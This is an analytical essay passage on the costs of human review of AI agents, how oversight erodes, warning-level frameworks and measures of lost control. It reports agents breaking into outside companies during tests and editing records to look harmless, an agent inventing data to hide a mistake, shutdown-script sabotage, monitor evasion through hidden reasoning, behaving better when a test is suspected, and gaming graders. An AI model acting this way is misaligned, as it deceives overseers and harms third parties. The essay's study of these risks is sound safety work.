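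All this assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. Suppose the expected loss averages 50 cents a prompt, but 90% of it comes from one prompt in a hundred. That prompt has an expected loss of $45, so it's well worth reading, while the other 99 aren't. An operator who can tell which prompts are risky therefore has a financial reason to keep human approval for those and drop it for the rest.

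A company can also drop a worthwhile review and see no harm for years. At 100 prompts a day, a programmer answers about 25,000 in a working year. If one in 100,000 would cause a $300,000 loss, the expected loss is $3 per prompt, and review prevents about $10,200 of expected losses a year at a cost of about $6,900. But a company that drops it has a 78% chance of getting through the first year without an incident (0.99999²⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78). A manager who judged by an incident-free year would conclude that the review had been a waste of money.

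### When someone else bears the loss

An operator that considers only its own costs will ignore harm to outsiders when deciding whether to review an agent's actions. Suppose those actions cause an expected loss of $1.50 per prompt to the operator and $3 to other people. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions prevents 61 cents of harm per prompt, more than twice the cost of the review. But only 20 cents of that is the operator's own loss, which is less than the review costs, so the operator saves money by dropping it.

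Liability puts some of the missing harm back into the operator's calculation:

*loss the operator counts = its own loss + outsiders' loss × share it expects to pay*

In this example, the operator would keep the review if it expected to pay at least 18% of outsiders' losses. To be paid, a victim has to trace the harm, win a claim and collect the money. If half of the victims trace the harm, half of those win, and the winners recover 60% of their losses, the operator expects to pay only 15%, which is too little for it to keep the review. If 80% of victims could trace the harm and the other rates stayed the same, it would expect to pay 24% and would keep the review.

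Logs and incident reports help investigators, and liability barely works without them. When Anthropic contacted two of the companies that Claude had broken into during tests, neither had noticed anything, so they couldn't have made a claim if Anthropic hadn't told them.

Liability doesn't necessarily lead operators to require human approval. An operator that had to pay for all the harm its agent caused would want whichever check prevented the most harm per dollar, which would often be an automatic check or a tighter limit on what the agent can access. An operator might also keep a human approver mainly to have someone to blame, which would make control look tighter than it is.

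A small company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it owns, so a very large potential loss may influence it no more than a moderate one. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer charged careless operators more or required specific safeguards, such as separate backups. With a flat premium, the operator would have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. An insurer's terms did not visibly change how anyone supervised an AI system in any of the cases described earlier. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk, since only about half of the companies in Dataiku's survey could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done.

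### How extra output puts pressure on review

Reading time may be a small part of what approval prompts cost, because an agent does no work while it waits for approval. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. If that extra work is worth 25% of an $800 working day, the prompts cost $200 a day instead of $28, and the expected loss needed to justify them rises from about $2 to about $15.

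The 25% figure is probably a poor guide to the value of dropping prompts, because these customers chose auto mode, and teams with more work to delegate may have been more likely to choose it. The pressure to drop prompts is clearer at one customer, the software company Gusto. Its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass permission checks altogether, so without automatic checks they would probably have worked with none.

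Similar pressure affects the review of finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted code changes per engineer within a year. Submissions per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Total volume roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review.

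The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that an automatic reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table converts the human shares into amounts of work, assuming they start from the same period as the volume figures.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
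| Code changes (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and commented on more of them, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Human oversight therefore appears to have increased if measured by reviewers' workload, but decreased if measured by the share of changes that people reviewed.

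The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't rule out defects that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusual in having unlimited AI budgets and a public target. The target counted accepted changes and didn't measure how well anyone reviewed them, so the company could meet it while human review became less thorough.

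Other companies have responded by assigning more people to review code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined work records from 718 companies. After adopting coding agents, companies produced about 23% more code changes but finished at most 12% more coding tasks. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent more work back for revision.

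In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, software developer Woodruff (2026) describes an updated version of the study from November. The update estimates that labour spent on review rose by 43% while labour spent on coding fell by 23%, with no significant change in bug reports. Days earlier, Woodruff had argued that most teams rubber-stamp AI-written code when they receive too much of it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. However, the companies studied pay for software that analyses their engineers' work, so they may be more disciplined than most.

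This is encouraging for human control, but slow review also gives companies a strong reason to weaken that control. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. A company whose review sped up would produce about 2.8 times as much as one whose review didn't. It could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or simply by letting an AI approve more of the code. Woodruff points out that approval times would fall either way, so a manager might not know for months which had happened.

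Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even wider gap between writing software and releasing it. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools saved 180% more changes to their code and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software.

They explain the gap by the human work that comes after the coding, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, output is:

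*Y = 1 / ∛(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)*

Here, C is the amount of code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But once the code has doubled, doubling human effort too would lift the gain from 21% to 100%. Speeding up review, or replacing the reviewer, is therefore worth far more once agents write most of the code. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer advises looking for places where people spend too much time and seeing how AI can help. In many software companies, the place where people spend too much time will be review.

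The same study gives companies a reason to resist this pressure. More apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but people didn't use new apps any more than before. If the extra software attracts no extra users, a company that weakens its review takes on more risk for little return. The study also lowers the earlier estimate of what prompts cost, because much of the increase in coding didn't carry through to releases. Developers with the full range of tools submitted about 150% more code changes for review, five times the rise in releases. If auto mode's 25% gain shrinks in the same proportion, it falls to 5%, or $40 a day, and the expected loss needed to justify reading prompts falls from $15 to about $3.

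In public code, people review less where there are more signs of automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. In the broadest sample, they reviewed less than 30% of the changes from "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents. Agents can't explain the whole gap, because people reviewed only about 50% of fleet operators' changes in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

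### What has made companies tighten control

Damaging incidents have changed companies' behaviour more clearly than anything else. Replit separated development databases from live ones after its agent deleted a customer's data, and Railway extended the delay before it deletes data after PocketOS lost its database. According to Woodruff, an engineer interviewed for Chen and Stratton's study said that AI-generated code had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior employee to approve such code.

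In the cost model, an incident raises the loss an operator expects. Warnings that cause no loss seem to have much less effect. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents scanning the internal network and let the test continue. They changed their rules after the agents had broken into another company. Companies also tend to fix the problem behind the last incident, and the next one may have a different cause.

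One company's disclosure can prompt another to look for problems of its own. Anthropic searched its old test runs because OpenAI had announced its break-in, and found incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. It may have feared that its reputation would suffer if someone else found any incidents first, or may have realised that its tests had the same weakness.

Legal pressure is harder to assess because it works slowly. State attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records after the Hugging Face attack, which makes a later lawsuit more credible. But this probably didn't cause OpenAI's main response, since the company had shut down nearly all work on the models involved within two days of its disclosure. A lawsuit would matter more for the next incident, if it convinced companies they would have to pay for harm to outsiders. It could also discourage the kind of voluntary disclosure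 that led Anthropic to search its records.

Large customers have some power to slow a change. Anthropic initially left auto mode off by default for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review it. By late November it was the default for them too, so they had gained about three months and the right to switch it off. Customers can also speed up a change. Garner Health, a health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, partly to stop maintaining lists of permitted commands by hand.

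Competition between developers can improve automatic checks while making human approval rarer. OpenAI released Auto-review a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode. A developer that kept asking users to approve every step would look slow beside its main rival. Anthropic also publicised an outside test in which its products resisted prompt injection better than OpenAI's, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its defences. Customers can compare how often attacks succeed much more easily than they can judge how well their own staff understand what an agent is doing.

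Companies that sell automatic oversight add to this pressure. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim calls the idea that people can supervise AI one decision at a time "a comforting fiction". He is probably right about systems that make millions of decisions an hour, but he co-founded Holistic AI, an AI governance company that stands to gain if businesses agree with him.

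AI developers sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI stopped training its main model after the July attack, and Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. Both were responding to serious, specific problems. It's less clear that a developer would accept a similar delay just because its monitoring covered too little of its agents' work, before anything had gone wrong.

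### Erosion without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument about competition to the whole of society. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. All three serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. All three also depend on human labour, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits, for example, would have less reason to represent its citizens.

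On one account, a company that keeps strict human oversight falls behind a rival that lets AI decide, and its managers must eventually copy that rival or lose the business. Companies and workers also invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, which leaves fewer people able to do the work. The companies that gain most can use their wealth to influence laws that might slow them down.

Better control of each AI system wouldn't solve this. In the hospital example from the first section, management keeps full control of its refund agent after it stops requiring the clerks' approval. If every hospital does the same and then stops employing clerks, each still controls its own agent, but the clerks can no longer gain anything by striking. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

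In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit how fast society does. They see institutions, meaning the established ways of organising knowledge, work and government, as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They also want society to become more resilient to failures that better-behaved models don't prevent.

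The output studies support their view of the present pace. Agents write far more code than companies manage to release, mostly because people and organisations haven't changed as fast as the tools. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, similarly reports that the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs and workplaces. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring. That fits a slow transition, but also Kulveit and colleagues' warning about skills, because a company that stops hiring beginners will later have fewer experienced people to review its agents' work.

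So far, keeping human review also seems to put companies at less of a disadvantage than *Gradual Disempowerment* would suggest. If agents raise a company's finished output by at most 12%, a rival that reviews carefully can probably survive. But the model in which faster review leads to 2.8 times as much output implies a much larger disadvantage by 2031. The review bottleneck can therefore protect human control now and later become the main reason to remove that control.

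*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI will advance without interruption while people gradually lose power. This may be another weakness in the disempowerment argument, because mass unemployment or a disastrous failure could provoke a backlash that interrupts AI's progress. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies enriched by AI could use their influence over politics and culture to weaken any backlash.

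The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether people will do less of the checking. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every human bottleneck. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing. The two sides mainly disagree about whether institutions can choose which human checks to drop, or whether competition will determine which ones go.

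Driverless taxis fit Kapoor and colleagues' argument better. California let companies remove the safety driver in stages, required permits and crash reports, and kept the power to reverse its decision. Coding agents fit *Gradual Disempowerment* better, because Anthropic's auto mode went from a research preview to the default for individual subscribers in less than five months without needing any public body's approval. Anthropic made it the default within weeks of disclosing that its own models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's evidence indicates that the change made users safer, but it also left them with fewer decisions to make.

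## Signs that control is being lost

If control erodes through many small decisions, such as changing a default setting, no single event will make the loss obvious, so people will need signs they can check from year to year. Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the Cold War, when they watched for military build-ups that might precede an attack. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) adapted their method to AI.

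### Indicators and indications

In their IST framework, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define an indicator as a behaviour that would be worrying if an AI system showed it, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour, in real use or in an experiment. For example, taking access that nobody granted is an indicator, and the PocketOS agent's use of a token from an unrelated file would count as an indication.

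They list seven indicators:

- scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one
- drift, a gradual weakening of a model's good behaviour

Several of these signs depend on what the system was trying to do, which is hard to establish from a log. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify the 2025 deletion of a database by Replit's AI agent as deception, self-preservation and scheming. They say the agent invented over 4,000 user records to hide its mistake and falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible. The rollback claim could also have been an ordinary error.

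The framework then sorts the evidence into warning levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call it a five-level scale, but it has six levels.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use; or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses; two or more indicators together; indicators becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
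| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

In February they took no position on which level the world had reached.

### Does Level 2 fit the summer's incidents?

On 6 August, IST placed the break-ins during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had reached live systems and that all the cases involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

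IST's own classification of the incidents suggests a higher level. IST identified two indicators in the attack on Hugging Face (unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation), which meets a condition for Level 3. It identified three in AISI's most serious case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), which meets a condition for Level 4. The agent in that case also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and strategic concealment is another condition for Level 4.

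The right level therefore depends on whether a case must meet all of a level's conditions or only one, which the February report doesn't make clear. If one were enough, the Replit deletion would have put the world at Level 4 in July 2025, which seems far too high for a mistake that the customer reversed with a rollback. If a case must meet them all, AISI's case falls short of Level 4, because such incidents weren't widespread and AISI found no real-world harm.

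Level 3 seems the best fit. Agents behaved similarly in tests run by three organisations, and at least two indicators appeared together. There was also some sign of growing capability. According to IST, earlier OpenAI models had given up at the same obstacle in the sandbox.

The main objection to any level above 1 is that the incidents began in tests. IST lists three conditions they shared: testers had switched off some safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Ordinary deployments probably combine all three much less often. But Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and an evaluation is no longer controlled once the agent is inside another company's database. The objection is stronger against Level 3, and someone who counted only incidents in ordinary use could reasonably stay at Level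 2.

Signs of lost control have also appeared in ordinary use. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili says people often dismiss worrying behaviour in deployed systems as "glitches".

A bigger weakness is that the framework doesn't define how many incidents are "isolated" or "widespread", or how long an incident should count. One bad case can raise the level, but it's unclear what would lower it.

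### Seven signs that people could measure

The table gives the latest values from the cases in earlier sections, except for the last row. Nobody has established safe limits for these measures, so the alarming values are rough judgements.

| Sign | Latest value | Direction | Alarming value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | OpenAI: about 75% to 94% of activity by its strongest internal agents. Anthropic: 0.02% to 100%, depending on the traffic | Probably rising | Below 90% for agents that can alter models, security or monitoring |
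| Catch rate on planted tests | Auto mode: 89% of clearly dangerous commands, 93% of Apollo Research's artificial attacks | Rising on Apollo's attacks | Below 80%, or a clear fall on the same test when a new model arrives |
| Delay before detection | AISI: 3 days. OpenAI: 9 days. Anthropic: up to about 3 months | Unknown, though new rules aim for minutes | Over an hour for agents with internet access |
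| Incidents that outsiders found first | 1 of 5 | Unknown | More than half |
| Success in stopping agents | AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour. OpenAI missed one model version for 6 days | Unknown | Any agent that keeps running despite a deliberate attempt to stop it |
| Reversible actions | At most about 99.2% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample | Unknown | Below 98% |
| Awareness of being tested | Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 58% of Apollo Research's test scenarios | Apparently rising | Misbehaviour twice as common when the model doesn't suspect a test |

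OpenAI's coverage may already be at an alarming level, since most of METR's range lies below 90%. But that range is for all of the strongest agents' work, and coverage may be higher for the most sensitive part.

The table gives catch rates for auto mode because there is less evidence on the monitors that watch developers' internal agents. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that the blogger miclchen wrote with an AI model, quotes OpenAI as saying that it can't confidently quantify how much its monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to slip sabotage into OpenAI's code, but OpenAI considers the test unrealistically easy.

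In a harder test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a secret side task. The model evaded detection 18% of the time with extended reasoning, and 46% of the time when it could reason in a fully hidden scratchpad. It mentioned the side task in its written reasoning only 26% of the time, down from 74% for earlier models, so monitors that rely on readable reasoning may miss more of this behavior.

An hour's delay is alarming because Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 outside systems in about that time. Even a minute is too long for some actions, such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

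The five incidents in the fourth row are the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three and AISI's one. Hugging Face was the only victim to notice the incident before the tester did. A low share of incidents noticed first by victims could mean that testers are good at finding incidents or, as Anthropic's cases suggest, that victims are bad at finding them.

Comparing what insiders and outsiders find can also give a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody has found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish by catching them twice:

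*estimated total = found by insiders × found by outsiders ÷ found by both*

If insiders find 20 incidents, outsiders find 10, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The two groups have found 25 between them, so about 15 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the groups search independently, but easily noticed incidents are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

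Attempts to stop agents have mostly worked, but there have been few, and nobody publishes a success rate. In a 2025 experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, Palisade Research tested whether models would let a shutdown script interrupt their work. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it for some models. This was a laboratory result with a model that is now old. An operator can also cut off an agent's computer without the agent's cooperation. Operators could measure the success rate in deployment with unannounced drills in which they try to shut down working agents and record how many stop and how quickly.

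Like the catch rate, the share of reversible actions has to be read alongside the total number of actions. If 99.2% of actions are reversible, an operator whose agents take 10,000 actions a week can't undo about 80 of them, and one whose agents take 100,000 can't undo about 800.

### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, most other measurements will look too good. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 58% of test runs but only 4% of runs in real use, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 2.7%, while the rate in real use will be about 4.8%. If it learned to recognise 95% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 1.2% without any improvement in real use.

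There is some evidence that models behave differently when they detect a possible test. According to miclchen, GLM-5, an open-weight model, misbehaved significantly less when its output mentioned that it might be in a test. That could be because the scenarios that looked most artificial were also the least tempting. But Anthropic found that suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested can increase misbehaviour, which suggests that this representation itself affects behaviour.

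The problem may be getting worse. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest flagship model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

Models are less likely to suspect they are being tested when tests are more realistic. OpenAI builds some tests from past conversations with identifying details removed, and models suspect these much less often. AISI built a simulated workplace for coding agents that models couldn't reliably tell from real use. However, when researchers asked them directly, the models could still distinguish a test of their alignment from a harmless task because of the task itself.

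Mistaking real use for a test can be more dangerous than mistaking a test for real use. In the summer's incidents, Claude attacked real companies partly because it believed, or persuaded itself, that they were part of a simulation. OpenAI found that GPT-5 thought it might be undergoing an evaluation in 10% of ordinary conversations, and GPT-5.1 in 4%. Developers should therefore measure how often a model makes each mistake. It would be safest if a model behaved the same way whether or not it believed it was being tested.

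### Is oversight keeping up with capability?

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, within a year.

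The original method fits a curve of roughly this form to a model's results:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)*

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 75% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an even wider range for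 Claude Opus 4.6, estimating its horizon at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain away the recent growth, which comes from much longer tasks.

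A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds in half of its attempts at work that would take a person 27 hours. It doesn't measure how long people leave agents alone, because an agent may finish the work much faster and its operator decides how long it runs unattended. The failure rate is a good reason to check on agents often, and most Claude Code turns in Anthropic's data lasted under a minute. But an operator can also leave a weak agent running all weekend. OpenAI's agents spent days on tasks that were probably impossible, so their success rate didn't indicate how long they would go unsupervised.

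Longer tasks leave more to review. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, a 27-hour task needs 2.7 hours of review and a 270-hour task needs 27 hours. Few operators would spend 27 hours reviewing each task.

Capability has also grown unevenly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models did improve in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar." Designing evaluations is oversight work, so if AI improves faster at carrying out tasks than at judging them, automatic oversight could fall behind the agents it is meant to check.

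Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He finds that, for tasks models complete 80% of the time, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark hours as hours of ordinary work. It is less reassuring about control, because breaking into a computer system, where an agent can check for itself whether a password works, is closer to a benchmark task than most office work is.

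There is no similar curve for oversight. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) listed plans to measure how the effectiveness of automatic monitors changes with scale, but the figures available for now are scattered. Auto mode's miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks fell by less than half, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, code grew faster than the number of reviewers. These figures can't show how far oversight has fallen behind, but none suggests that it is improving tenfold a year.

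Oversight may also have less time to catch up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

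### False alarms and gamed measures

Better monitoring can look like worse behaviour. A rough correction is to divide the number of detected incidents by the chance of detecting one:

*estimated incidents = detected incidents ÷ (share of activity examined × catch rate)*

Suppose a company examines a random quarter of its agents' activity, catches 80% of the harmful actions in that sample, and finds 10. The estimated total is 50. The next year it examines all activity, still catches 80% of harmful actions, and finds 40. Detected incidents have quadrupled, but the estimated total is still 50. A newspaper that reported only the detected incidents would describe a crisis, and the company would get bad publicity for examining more of its agents' activity.

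Disclosure dates can mislead in the same way. Three organisations' incidents became public within two weeks of each other, which looked like a sudden increase, but Anthropic's earliest had happened in April. A chart of incidents should use the date each one happened. Even then, its most recent months will always show too few, because some incidents haven't come to light yet.

Companies can also improve each measure without improving control. They could raise coverage by leaving hard-to-monitor work out of the total, or raise the catch rate by planting easier attacks. They could shorten the recorded delay by measuring it from when someone notices a problem, as the reporting laws do. Awareness of testing is the most worrying example, because a developer could improve the score by training a model to stop mentioning that it might be in a test, which would also remove the evidence of that awareness.

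Some of this would be unintentional, as when OpenAI and METR counted different traffic in their coverage figures. An outside body could make gaming harder by choosing the planted attacks, keeping them secret and defining the total in advance. It would need to replace the attacks regularly, because developers would learn from the ones their monitors missed.

### Two judgements of the danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. As miclchen summarises it, the report adds that systems are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

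The *International AI Safety Report* is reassuring because it argues that current systems can't escape or resist control, and so aren't a danger however badly they behave. This is the simplest kind of safety argument, but it weakens as models improve. METR relied on it for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes was well below what METR thought a model would need to survive and spread by itself. The best public models now have a horizon about ten times as long. The report also came out before the summer's incidents, in which agents got out of sandboxes and coordinated with each other. People could still stop those agents, so the report's conclusion may still be correct, but with less margin.

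Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to do whatever scores well might eventually take control of the grading, or of the people who do it, because that scores best.

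The Hugging Face attack closely fits the first part of that argument, because hundreds of agents broke into a company mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. It is much less certain that such behavior would lead to a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their attack was conspicuous enough for Hugging Face to detect. A takeover would require agents to stay hidden or become impossible to stop.

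The two judgements are compatible because they cover different periods. The *International AI Safety Report* assessed the systems available at the time, while Christiano was talking about the next three years. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, three years would bring ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, METR's chart doesn't measure the likelihood of a takeover. The trend may well slow, too. But if growth stayed close to that rate, an argument based on what today's models can't do would be out of date long before the three years ended.

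Christiano's fear would look much more plausible if agents in real use began hiding their actions from people as carefully as some hid them from an automated scorer, or if one kept itself running after its operator tried to stop it. It would look less plausible if several generations of more capable models passed secret, realistic tests without cheating more often, and behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test.
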